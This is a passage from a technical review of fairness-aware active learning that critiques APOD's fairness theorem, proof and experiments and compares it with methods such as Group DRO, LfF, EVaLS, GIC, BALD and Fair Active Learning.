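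Active selection can also skew CGL's random labels. Suppose that half of the annotated blond people are men, compared with about 6% of all blond people in CelebA. Suppose also that the predictor is uncertain about 20% of blond people of each sex and correct about the rest. CGL would label half of the uncertain people as men, matching the annotated proportion, and so add about 2,430 randomly chosen people to a group with 1,110 correctly identified men. The measured gap would be about 35% of the real one, compared with 80% if CGL used the true proportions. The confidence threshold can also be wrong, because a predictor's accuracy on deliberately difficult people may not reflect its accuracy on everyone else.

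A developer with a budget of 300 annotations could therefore draw the first 100 at random within each outcome class and use them to estimate the group proportions and set the confidence threshold. The other 200 could go to people whose predicted group is uncertain or whose predicted subgroup is rare. The developer should keep some of the random examples out of the predictor's training so that the threshold stays reliable.

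## What the fairness bound for active selection guarantees

Wang and colleagues support APOD with experiments and a theorem. The theorem bounds the difference in expected loss between two groups, and they argue that both of APOD's selection steps tighten this bound. Such a guarantee would help a developer who cannot measure the gap in the pool. However, the theorem bounds how badly the classifier does on either group, not how unequally it treats them, and its proof contains several errors.

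### The theorem

Let $g_a$ be the classifier's average loss over all members of group $a$, and let $\tilde{a}$ be the group with the larger average. If the average loss on the annotated examples is at most $\epsilon$, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|g_0-g_1| \le \epsilon + \min\left\{ L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2N_{\tilde{a}}}},\; (K_\ell+K_hL)\,\delta_{\tilde{a}} \right\}.$$

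The difference between the groups is at most the training loss plus the smaller of two terms, a counting term and a coverage term. The counting term shrinks as $N_{\tilde{a}}$, the number of annotated members of the worse-off group, grows. The coverage term shrinks as $\delta_{\tilde{a}}$, the largest distance from a member of that group to the nearest annotated example of either group, falls. $L$ is the largest loss in the pool, and the constants $K_\ell$ and $K_h$ limit how quickly the loss and the outcome probabilities can change with distance.

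The table shows the counting term at 95% confidence.

| Annotated members of the worse-off group | Largest loss 1 | Largest loss 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Halving the term takes four times as many annotations. Assuming a largest loss of 1 is optimistic, because APOD uses cross-entropy, which is 4.6 when the classifier gives a person's real outcome a probability of 1%. By comparison, a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69.

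### The proof

The argument runs as follows:

1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random draws is likely to be from the population average. For each group, this gives $g_a \le \epsilon + L\sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)/(2N_a)}$.
2. Losses cannot be negative, so the difference between two average losses is at most the larger one. Step 1 therefore gives the limit with the counting term.
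3. Pair each member of the worse-off group with the nearest annotated example, at distance $d$. Between the two, the outcome probabilities differ by at most $K_h d$, which changes the expected loss by at most $K_hLd$. The loss for a given outcome differs by at most $K_\ell d$.
4. Take the expected loss at the annotated example to be at most $\epsilon$. The other person's expected loss is then at most $\epsilon + (K_\ell + K_hL)d$.
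5. Since $d$ is never more than $\delta_{\tilde{a}}$, this gives the limit with the coverage term. Keep the smaller of the two limits.

### Error is not inequality

Step 2 replaces the difference between the groups' losses with the larger of the two losses. A classifier with an average loss of 0.30 for both women and men therefore gets the same limit as one with 0.30 for women and 0.05 for men, even though their gaps are 0 and 0.25. APOD's fairness penalty does not appear in the proof. The penalty usually raises the classification loss, and therefore $\epsilon$, so the limit can rise even when the classifier becomes fairer.

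A gap in average loss is also different from an equalized odds gap. The classifier in the earlier CelebA example had true positive rates of 0.90 for women and 0.40 for men, and false positive rates of 0.06 and 0.01. It misclassifies 7.0% of women but only 2.2% of men, because very few men are blond. If the losses follow the same pattern, women are the worse-off group in the theorem, even though the classifier misses 60% of blond men. Annotating more blond men would not reduce the counting term. Annotating 300 women, instead of the 174 expected in a random sample of 300, would reduce it only from 0.09 to 0.07.

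A subgroup can have a high error rate even when the average loss is low. In a two-class problem, every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so if women's average loss is at most 0.22, the classifier can be wrong about up to 32% of them. In the example of 800 borrowers, 40% of the women repaid, so the classifier could refuse 79% of those who repaid without exceeding that average loss. Conversely, a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly, with a confidence of 0.99 for men and 0.60 for women, has a loss gap of 0.50 but an equalized odds gap of zero.

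### Errors in the proof

Step 1 uses the average loss of all annotated examples as if it were the average for one group. Suppose a lender has randomly annotated 200 men with an average loss of 0.05 and 100 women with an average loss of 0.35, and that these match the population averages. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.15 and, if the largest possible loss is 1, the counting term is 0.12. The theorem limits the gap between the groups to 0.27, but the real gap is 0.30. Using each group's own training loss would fix this.

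The independence assumption is harder to repair, because APOD chooses each person based on earlier annotations. Suppose that 80% of women have a loss of 0.1 and the other 20%, whom the attribute predictor mistakes for men, have a loss of 0.9, so the average loss for all women is 0.26. If the loop annotates 400 women from the first group and none from the second, step 1 gives an upper bound of 0.16, which is below the true average. More annotations from the first group would lower the bound toward 0.10.

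Hoeffding's inequality also requires the classifier to be fixed before the sample is drawn, but APOD trains its classifier on the annotated people's outcomes. A classifier head that memorised those outcomes would have a training loss near zero, even if its loss on everyone else were high.

Step 4 treats an average as if it held at every point. Suppose the lender has annotated 100 borrowers, 95 with a loss of 0.05 and five with a loss of 2, so $\epsilon$ is 0.15. Suppose every other borrower has the same embedding and outcome as one of these 100, so the coverage radius is zero. If 30% of women match the five badly predicted borrowers and no men do, the average loss is 0.64 for women and 0.05 for men. The gap is 0.59, nearly four times the theorem's limit. Sener and Savarese, whose argument Wang and colleagues adapted, avoid this problem by assuming zero loss at every labelled example.

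Another difficulty is that a footnote in the APOD paper defines the outcome probabilities in step 3 as the classifier's own predictions, so the expected loss measures only how unsure the classifier is. If the classifier gives the wrong outcome a probability of 0.99, the expected loss is 0.06 but the actual loss is 4.6. Sener and Savarese instead use the real outcome probabilities, which they assume change smoothly with distance. They also note that their analysis does not extend to cross-entropy.

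### Why the theorem does not justify both steps

Only the smaller of the counting term and the coverage term counts toward the bound. Wang and colleagues argue that using both selection steps is better than using either alone, because group selection lowers the counting term and individual selection lowers the coverage term, but this does not follow. If the counting term is 0.12 and the coverage term is 3, cutting the coverage term to 2 does not change the bound, and choosing people at random within the selected subgroup would give the same bound. Equilbey's tests on digits suggest that the coverage term may rarely be the smaller one on a small budget. The bound can also rise even when the smaller term falls, because $\epsilon$ changes whenever APOD retrains the head.

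The original core-set theorem adds its two terms, so coverage always affects its bound. Its random term depends on the size of the pool rather than the number of labelled examples, and is only 0.007 for a pool of 30,000 with a largest loss of 1. The medical survey experiment in which both of APOD's steps helped is evidence that does not depend on either theorem.

### What survives

If both groups have a low average loss, the difference between those averages must still be small. A corrected coverage bound would also hold no matter how the developer chose the examples. The correction would have to replace $\epsilon$ with the largest expected loss at any annotated example, assume that the true outcome probabilities change smoothly with distance, and add a small term for the randomness of the pool.

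Even this repaired version addresses a problem that hardly arises in the main case, where the lender can calculate every borrower's loss but does not know which borrowers are women and which are men.

### What an adaptive guarantee would need

A useful guarantee would bound the chosen fairness gap itself, for the final classifier on the whole population. It would have to account for how earlier annotations influence later choices, for the classifier being fitted to the annotated people, and, if the method relies on guesses about group membership, for errors in those guesses.

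Importance weighting can correct for the influence of earlier annotations. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the learner sees examples one at a time and requests the outcome label of example $t$ with a probability $p_t$ that may depend on everything seen so far. Each labelled example gets a weight of $1/p_t$, so an example with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 examples. The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the real loss. APOD's max-min rule does not allow such weights, because it selects one candidate with certainty and gives all the others no chance. *UPAL* (2011) shows how to adapt a similar rule for a fixed pool by turning uncertainty into selection probabilities instead of always taking the most uncertain example.

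Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, if every $p_t$ is at least $p_{\min}$ and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the estimate for every classifier in a finite set $H$ is within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\gamma)}{T}}$$

of its real loss, where $T$ is the number of examples seen. The proof allows for adaptive choices because the error added at each step averages zero given everything that came before. The term $\ln|H|$ accounts for choosing a classifier after seeing the data, which APOD's theorem ignores.

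The bound is loose on a small budget. If the lender annotates each of 30,000 borrowers with a probability of 1%, or about 300 in total, the bound is 1.57 even for a single fixed classifier, which is more than the largest possible loss. A calculation that also used the variance of the weighted losses would give about 0.16. An active rule would give some people a probability below 1%, and *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that the weights add variance of their own.

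A newer bound, from *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026), replaces the size of $H$ with a measure of how much the final classifier's losses reveal about which examples it learned from, so the bound is not automatically useless for a large network. It still requires a minimum selection probability, and it holds only on average over repetitions of the whole process, not for one particular classifier.

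These three methods concern outcome labels. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) applies similar weights to group labels, annotating people near the top of a ranking more often than those further down. The weighted estimates of fairness were unbiased and better than those from uniform random sampling. The method measures the fairness of a given ranking but does not train a fairer one.

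For training with guessed groups, Sohoni and colleagues prove that if the attribute predictor's error rate is at most $r$ in every group, the worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable value by at most order $r/q + 1/\sqrt{qn}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $q$ is the rarest group's share and $n$ is the size of the whole training set. They assume that the examples with group labels are chosen at random, but how these examples are chosen affects the bound only through $r$. An active method might therefore be able to use the bound if a separate random sample confirmed $r$. The predictor would have to be extremely accurate. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, for example, so an error rate of 0.85% already makes $r/q$ equal to 1.

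Molina, Loiseau and colleagues (2023), in *Trading-off price for data quality to achieve fair online allocation*, study the adaptive purchase of information about sensitive attributes. An advertiser decides whether to show an advertisement to each of $T$ users and can first buy data that help to reveal the user's gender. The objective is the total reward minus the cost of the data and a penalty for unfairness. Their algorithm's total shortfall from an ideal strategy grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per user approaches zero as $T$ grows. They also show that always buying from the single best source can be much worse than mixing sources at random. These results apply to decisions about a stream of users, not to training a classifier on a partly annotated dataset.

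### Guarantees that do not depend on the selection rule

Another approach, used in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), is to train a classifier against the least favourable assignment of the missing group labels within an allowed set. If the true assignment is in that set, the resulting worst-group loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss for the training data, however the developer chose which examples to annotate. Sohoni and colleagues warn that this bound may be quite loose.

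Active annotation could tighten such limits. In the example of 800 borrowers, the classifier refused 72 of the 480 who repaid. Suppose the lender knows from an anonymous survey that 80 of the 480 are women, but not which ones. The table shows what the lender can conclude as it annotates the 72 refused borrowers.

| Refused repayers annotated | Women among them | Women's true positive rate | Men's rate minus women's |
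|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.10 to 1.00 | −0.18 to 0.90 |
| 36 | 16 | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.60 |
| 72 | 32 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

After 36 annotations, the lender can be certain that the classifier disadvantages women who repaid, and after 72 it knows the exact gap in the pool. Neither result requires random sampling. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) applies the same principle but requests a model's predictions instead of group labels. Its algorithm finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the predictions received so far, and stops when the two values are close enough.

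The limits in the table apply to one classifier and the borrowers in the pool. A retrained classifier will refuse some people the original approved, and the lender would have to annotate them, although the labels it has already bought remain valid. Applying the result to future borrowers also adds sampling error. With only 80 women who repaid, the standard error of their true positive rate is about 0.055.

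## Experiments against random, full and no annotation

The theorem gives little reason to expect that APOD reduces bias, so the case for the method depends on experiments. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven other methods on five datasets. At the same accuracy, APOD was fairer than every method that used the same number of group labels, and about as fair as a method that used all the group labels. However, Wang and colleagues did not include stratified random annotation, and several of the other methods were at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how they chose examples.

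### Datasets and budgets

Wang and colleagues used a quarter of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and half for testing. They set the budget as a share of the training examples. The last column of the table shows this share as a number of labels.

| Task | Sensitive attribute | Group worse off after ordinary training | Examples in total | Examples for training | Budget | Group labels |
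|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Sex | Women | 30,162 | 7,540 | 0.4% | 30 |
| MEPS: heavy use of medical care | Race (white or non-white) | Non-white people | 15,830 | 3,957 | 0.8% | 32 |
| Loan default | Age (above or below 35) | Younger people | 30,000 | 7,500 | 0.4% | 30 |
| German credit: good or bad risk | Age (above 35 or not) | Younger people | 4,521 | 1,130 | 2% | 23 |
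| CelebA: wavy hair | Sex | Men | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3% | 37 |
| CelebA: young | Sex | Women | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3% | 37 |

The paper gives the first three budgets in per mille (4‰, 8‰ and 4‰), which is easy to misread as per cent. That mistake would give the Adult dataset about 300 labels instead of 30. Only the per mille figures fit the paper's statement that APOD needs labels for less than 3% of the data.

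The experiments use budgets of 23 to 37 labels, about a tenth of what many organisations could afford. The true budgets may be larger, because APOD starts with up to nine labelled examples and the paper sets the number of rounds equal to the number of available annotations. If the starting examples are not counted in the budget, a budget of 30 could mean as many as 39 labels.

The German credit data also look wrong. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, a guide to fairness software, describes this dataset as 1,000 people with 20 attributes, but Wang and colleagues list 4,521 people with 16. Their figures match a small version of another public dataset, Bank Marketing, which records whether customers opened a term deposit. If they used that dataset by mistake, the result is still a valid test of APOD, but not on credit risk.

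### Comparisons with random annotation

Wang and colleagues tested two forms of random annotation, both with APOD's fairness penalty. In one, they drew all the examples at the start and then trained the classifier. In the other, they drew one example at a time and retrained after each, as APOD does.

They compared the one-off version with APOD on all six tasks. For each method, they varied the penalty strength $\lambda$ up to 2 and plotted accuracy against fairness. APOD was fairer at the same accuracy, and one-off random annotation was almost the worst method in this comparison. The results appear only as curves, so the size of APOD's advantage is unclear.

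Some of this advantage may come from having more saved heads to choose from, rather than from the choice of examples. With 30 annotations, APOD has 30 saved heads, and a method that draws its whole sample at the start may have fewer.

The step-by-step comparison is fairer. Wang and colleagues ran it on Adult and Loan default and plotted the equalized odds measure after each annotation, so the choice among saved heads could not affect the result. Fairness improved with more labels under every method, but it improved faster, levelled off earlier and ended at a better level under APOD than under random annotation or uncertainty sampling. This is the paper's best evidence that active selection helps. It also suggests that a developer with a very small budget gains the most from it, although results from two datasets do not establish whether the advantage would last up to 300 labels on others.

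Wang and colleagues say all the methods improve because the annotated set comes to resemble the whole dataset. This makes sense for random annotation, but APOD is designed to select an unrepresentative set. Their plots of the annotated people in MEPS and Adult show that APOD chose more members of the disadvantaged group with a positive outcome than random annotation did. A larger sample of this scarce subgroup is a more likely reason for APOD's improvement.

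If so, a simple quota might achieve much of the same effect. In Adult, about a quarter of the people have high incomes, and about 15% of those are women. A random sample of 30 contains about one high-income woman on average. About a third of the time it contains none, and the penalty cannot be used to compare the true positive rates. Reserving half the sample for people with high incomes would raise the average to 2.2 and lower the chance of finding none to about 9%. Wang and colleagues knew everyone's income, so they could have tested this without extra labels.

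All the results are averages over five runs. With so few labels, random annotation can vary a lot between runs. If the equalized odds gap had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs for each of two methods, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.03, so an advantage of less than about 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The paper has error bars for the step-by-step comparison but no significance tests.

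### Comparisons with other selection rules

On all six tasks, APOD was also fairer than two standard active learning rules, uncertainty sampling based on the outcome prediction and core-set selection from the whole pool. All three methods used the same fairness penalty and budget, so these comparisons test the choice of examples more directly than the comparisons with Group DRO or Learning from Failure below.

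Neither baseline uses information about groups, so it is unsurprising that APOD, which predicts everyone's group, does better. A stronger baseline would use the same predictions more simply, for example by annotating equal numbers of people from each predicted subgroup.

The earlier test on MEPS, which removed one of APOD's two selection steps at a time, comes closest to this. Without group selection, APOD uses the same formula as the core-set rival, so only the version that draws people at random from the worst guessed subgroup adds a new comparison. The full method outperformed that version, but both kept changing the targeted subgroup, so the result does not show whether changing it was necessary.

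A third rival, an altered version of fair active learning, tells us very little about selection. The original method needs to know everyone's group in advance, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it. Their version chooses the person who maximises

$$\alpha \cdot \text{accuracy} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{improvement in fairness},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. But it trains the classifier only on the annotated people and without a fairness penalty. On Loan default, it would have to learn to predict defaults from 30 people, while APOD learns from 7,500. APOD could win this comparison even if its selection rule were no better than chance.

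### Comparison with full annotation

Wang and colleagues found that APOD was about as fair as Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which used the group labels of all the training examples. On Loan default, APOD achieved this with 30 labels, compared with 7,500 for Group DRO.

Group DRO trains a classifier to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It solves

$$\min_\theta \max_q \; \sum_a q_a \bar{\ell}_a(\theta),$$

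where $\bar{\ell}_a$ is the average loss of group $a$ and the weights $q_a$ add up to one. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss.

The version of Group DRO in these experiments uses only two groups, such as men and women, instead of the four subgroups that also depend on the outcome. The fairness measures, however, compare people with the same outcome. In the earlier CelebA example, where women had the higher overall error rate, two-group Group DRO would probably concentrate on women and might do nothing for blond men. APOD penalises differences in the true and false positive rates, which is much closer to what the experiments measure.

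The result therefore shows that a few labels with a well-matched penalty can rival thousands with a poorly matched one. Whether additional labels would help under the same penalty remains untested. Testing this would require training with APOD's penalty on all 7,500 group labels and comparing the result with the version that used 30.

### Other limits of the experiments

The fairness measures may miss some of the remaining bias. On MEPS, German credit and Loan default, Wang and colleagues report only the ratio of true positive rates, so their results would not show whether the gap between false positive rates grew. On Adult and CelebA, they sum the signed differences in both rates, so differences with opposite signs can cancel.

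All the sensitive attributes have two values. The MEPS experiment groups everyone who is not white together, so a classifier could treat Black and Asian patients very differently without affecting the result. The experiments also simulated the annotators, by revealing a group label already in the dataset whenever a method selected an example. Real customers may refuse to answer, and an annotator who judges from a photograph may be wrong.

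Wang, Yin and colleagues, a different team, raise the second of these problems in their 2025 survey, objecting that APOD relies on manual labelling and cannot guarantee accurate labels. APOD is the only one of the 31 methods in their table that they describe as active learning. The survey is not a replication, and all the results above come from the team that designed APOD. That team released its code, so other researchers could add a stratified random baseline fairly easily.

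### Learning from Failure

Wang and colleagues also compared APOD with Learning from Failure (LfF), which uses no group labels. LfF trains two networks together. The first concentrates on examples that are easy to learn, so it tends to pick up the pattern that works for the majority. The second gives each example the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the first, biased network and $\ell_D$ is the loss of the second. If the biased network has a loss of 2.0 on a blond man and the second network has a loss of 0.5, his weight is 0.8. For a blond woman with losses of 0.05 and 0.20, the weight is 0.2.

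APOD was fairer than LfF at the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few human labels are more useful than automatic guesses for the whole dataset. But the two methods also train their classifiers differently, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the labels.

LfF may also have had unsuitable settings. When training its first network, LfF multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct outcome, so a larger $q$ favours easy examples more strongly. The original LfF experiments used $q=0.7$, but Wang and colleagues used values from 2.5 to 3. An example with $p=0.9$ has about three times the multiplier of one with $p=0.2$ when $q=0.7$, but about 91 times when $q=3$, so at the higher setting the first network learns almost nothing from examples with low $p$.

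### Newer methods without group labels

More recent methods nearly match full annotation on some image benchmarks. They look for a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but isn't part of what defines it. In Waterbirds, for example, the shortcut is the background, because most water birds appear on water.

EVaLS (Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling), which Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, introduced, uses only outcome labels. It works as follows:

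1. Train a network normally, and divide a held-out set of examples into two parts.
2. In the first part, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each outcome class.
3. Retrain the network's last layer on these examples.
4. Split each outcome class in the second part into two artificial groups in which the original network's predictions relate to the outcome as differently as possible.
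5. Try several values of $k$, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the worst artificial group.

High-loss examples come disproportionately from the minority and low-loss examples from the majority, so combining them gives a more balanced set. The artificial groups replace the group-labelled validation set that most similar methods, including SELF, need.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, try to infer the groups themselves. Their method, GIC, needs a second dataset in which the shortcut is stronger or weaker. Suppose that 90% of the birds photographed on water are water birds in the training data, but only 60% in the second dataset. The background then predicts the outcome differently in the two datasets, while the shape of the bird predicts it equally well in both. GIC trains an attribute predictor to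 minimise

$$H(y,\hat{a}) - \gamma\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{a}) \,\|\, P_{\text{second}}(y \mid \hat{a})\big),$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the guessed attribute and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the guess closely matches the outcome in the training data, and the second term rewards a guess whose relationship with the outcome changes. For birds on water, the divergence is 0.33 bits if the guess follows the background and zero if it follows the shape of the bird.

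The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. UrbanCars is a set of car photographs with two shortcuts, one of which has no labels. GIC's figures come from Han and Zou, and the others from Ghaznavi and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
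| GIC | Validation set | 86.3 | 89.4 | – |
| DFR | Held-out set used for training and validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 73.1 |

EVaLS used no group labels and achieved more than 90% of the improvement on CelebA that Group DRO achieved with all of them. GIC did slightly better than Group DRO on CelebA, but it used a group-labelled validation set to decide when to stop training. Han and Zou found that this early stopping was important, so GIC does not really suit developers without group labels.

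On UrbanCars, EVaLS did better than both methods given full group labels for one shortcut. In a related test on images with two artificial shortcuts, DFR's performance fell by about 35% when only one was labeled and the other had a 95% correlation with the outcome. Labeling sex may therefore do little to reduce age-related bias. APOD's experiments could not reveal this problem because they used only one attribute per task.

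### When group labels are still needed

These methods depend on the sensitive attribute acting as a strong shortcut. On the datasets with shortcuts, the share of minority examples differed between EVaLS's artificial groups by an average of 28.7 percentage points, but for the minority class of CivilComments it differed by only 0.8 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore excluded CivilComments and MultiNLI from the scope of the full method. They also warn that the method may struggle with small datasets and that it reduces average accuracy.

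Results for LFR, an earlier method by the same team, show how much the strength of the shortcut can matter. LFR also retrains the last layer on examples chosen by loss, but uses group labels to tune its settings. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) created versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their usual background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

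| Birds on their usual background | Ordinary training | LFR | DFR, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4 | 79.7 | 91.6 |
| 80% | 83.4 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| 90% | 76.4 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| 95% | 71.3 | 86.9 | 88.8 |

With the weakest shortcut, LFR did worse than ordinary training, and group labels added about 12 points. A large loss is a good sign that a bird is on the unusual background when few birds are, but when many are, it may only mean that the picture is hard to classify. The Adult dataset probably resembles the cases with weaker shortcuts, since men make up about 85% of people with high incomes and about 62% of the others.

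The groups that a method infers may also differ from those the developer cares about. GIC's mistakes on CelebA were mostly classifying women with short hair as men. Such mistakes can help when training blends pairs of images to break the link between hair colour and typical male or female appearance. GIC reached 89.4% on CelebA with this training, compared with 82.1% with Group DRO. But a bank that has to treat men and women equally needs to know its customers' sex, not which customers resemble typical men or women in its records.

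None of these papers directly compares APOD with EVaLS or GIC. APOD's CelebA experiments used 5,000 images and tested recognition of wavy hair and youth, while those for the newer methods used a much larger training set and tested recognition of blond hair. The measures also differ, although worst-group accuracy limits the possible gaps between groups. EVaLS has an accuracy of at least 85.3% in every CelebA subgroup, so its true positive rates for men and women can differ by at most 14.7 percentage points, and so can its false positive rates.

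Ghaznavi and colleagues could calculate that 85.3% only because the test images had group labels. A bank could train a classifier with EVaLS without asking any customer about their sex, but it would not know whether the method had reduced group bias. The bank might therefore do better to spend a small annotation budget on testing such a classifier than on training one with APOD.

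## Choosing outcome labels when group membership is known

Some organisations, like the loan consultancy in the introduction, know everyone's group but have to pay for outcome labels. A selection rule can then target women without guessing anyone's gender, but it can't reliably target women who repaid, because the organisation learns who repaid only by buying the label. The classifier also has to learn its main task from the purchased labels, so a poor selection can make it less accurate for everyone as well as less fair.

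### Ordinary active learning

A developer could simply use a standard selection rule that ignores groups. The evidence on whether this reduces group bias is mixed.

Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, generated images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue, and treated the colour as the group. In one dataset, one colour was rare. In the other, most images of each letter had the same colour, so a network could use colour as a shortcut. The researchers chose images with BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which scores an image by

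$$I = H\big(\bar{p}\big) - \overline{H(p)}.$$

The network predicts each image several times, with different parts switched off at random. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the runs assign probability 0.95 to "a" and the other half assign 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If every run assigns 0.5, the score is zero. BALD therefore favours images on which the runs disagree over those that are simply ambiguous.

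The table shows accuracy and the accuracy gap between colours after the researchers labelled 10% of each dataset. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Selection | Shortcut dataset, accuracy | Shortcut dataset, gap | Rare-colour dataset, accuracy | Rare-colour dataset, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.2% | 10.7 points | 88.5% | 4.7 points |
| Random, equal numbers of each colour | 86.9% | 10.3 points | 90.7% | 2.4 points |
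| BALD | 91.7% | 3.6 points | 94.1% | 2.1 points |

BALD improved both accuracy and fairness without using the colours, but on the rare-colour dataset a simple quota reduced the gap almost as much. The quota made little difference on the shortcut dataset, probably because the problem there was the pairing of colours with letters rather than a shortage of one colour. With a training penalty for encoding colour, BALD's gap on the shortcut dataset fell to 1.3 points, compared with 5.5 for random selection with the same penalty.

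These images had no wrong labels and little ambiguity, unlike most records about people. *ReSGrAL* (van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno, 2024) tested active learning on the Adult census data, hiding each person's income until a rule selected them. Its main results are averages over 30 splits of the data. Uncertainty sampling sometimes increased the demographic parity gap between men and women faster than it increased accuracy, and this gap could exceed the gap in the full dataset. On a simpler artificial fraud dataset, accuracy and unfairness rose together.

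The demographic parity gap can rise even as a classifier improves. About 31% of men and 11% of women in Adult have high incomes, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 0.20, while one that predicts a low income for everyone would have none. Some of the increase during active learning may therefore come from learning real income differences, although this can't explain a gap larger than the one in the data.

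ReSGrAL (Representative SubGroup Active Learning) is meant to limit the increase by dividing the pool into subgroups and choosing one person from each in every round. On Adult, the subgroups were 13 occupations, which correlate with sex. After 200 labels, ReSGrAL with uncertainty sampling had a gap of 0.175, compared with 0.275 for ordinary representative sampling, which picks people similar to many others. The two methods also use different selection rules, so the subgroup quotas may not account for the whole difference. The study's comparisons with random sampling appear only in charts.

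In a simulated fraud-detection task, Weerts and co-authors (2023) found that uncertainty sampling, an ordinary form of active learning, explored groups with little data and reduced the differences in false positive rates (cited in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary active learning may thus help when a group is underrepresented in the existing data and the model is uncertain about it, but the people the model is most uncertain about are not necessarily those whose labels would reduce bias.

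### A weighted sum of uncertainty and fairness

Anahideh and colleagues add fairness to the selection rule directly. Their method, Fair Active Learning (FAL), chooses the candidate $i$ that maximises

$$\alpha H_i + (1-\alpha)\big(F - \mathbb{E}[F_i]\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[F_i] = \sum_k p_i(k)\,F_{i,k}.$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the predicted outcome, $F$ is the current classifier's unfairness, and $F_{i,k}$ is its unfairness after retraining with outcome $k$ for candidate $i$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. To score one candidate, FAL:

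1. adds the candidate to the training set as if they had repaid, retrains the classifier and measures its unfairness;
2. does the same as if they had defaulted;
3. averages the two results, weighted by the current predicted probabilities;
4. rescales the expected improvement and the entropy to the same range, and combines them.

Suppose the lender's classifier has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and estimates a 70% chance that a candidate repaid. If a repayment label would lower the gap to 0.16 and a default label would raise it to 0.22, the expected gap is 0.178, an improvement of 0.022. This estimate depends on the classifier's probabilities, which are unreliable when it has been trained on only a few labels.

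The method also requires a lot of computation. In the researchers' COMPAS experiments, the pool contained about 3,500 people, so scoring everyone for both possible outcomes required about 7,000 retrainings per label. Starting with six labels and adding another 194 would take about 1.3 million retrainings.

A nested version avoids most of this work by considering only the candidates with the highest entropy. With 64 candidates, it needs 128 retrainings per label. Another version, which performed best in the researchers' tests, also duplicates a newly labelled person's record in the training set if the label made the classifier fairer. For linear models, a shortcut estimates the effect on fairness from covariances without retraining, but it produced less fair classifiers.

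Anahideh and colleagues compared FAL with random selection on COMPAS and Adult, using 200 labels and 30 random splits. With $\alpha=0.6$, FAL considerably reduced the dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute while keeping similar accuracy. Random selection did not match this, even when the classifier was trained with a fairness method. They report these results only in charts, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

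FAL can measure demographic parity on the original pool, but for equalized odds the developer must first label a separate random sample. If this sample uses 100 of 200 labels, only half the budget remains for active selection.

### Sampling the worst-off group

A cheaper approach is to find the group with the highest loss and buy the next label from that group. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, study this rule for min-max fairness, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Their basic algorithm works as follows:

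1. Measure each group's average loss on a fixed, labelled comparison set.
2. Draw a labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Use it to adjust the classifier by one small gradient step.
4. Repeat for $T$ rounds and average the classifier's parameters over all rounds.

This resembles APOD's subgroup rule, but it uses known groups and compares their overall losses instead of comparing people with the same outcome. For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, Abernethy and colleagues prove that

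$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g L_g(\bar{\theta})\Big] \le \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) + \frac{WK}{\sqrt{T}} + 2R.$$

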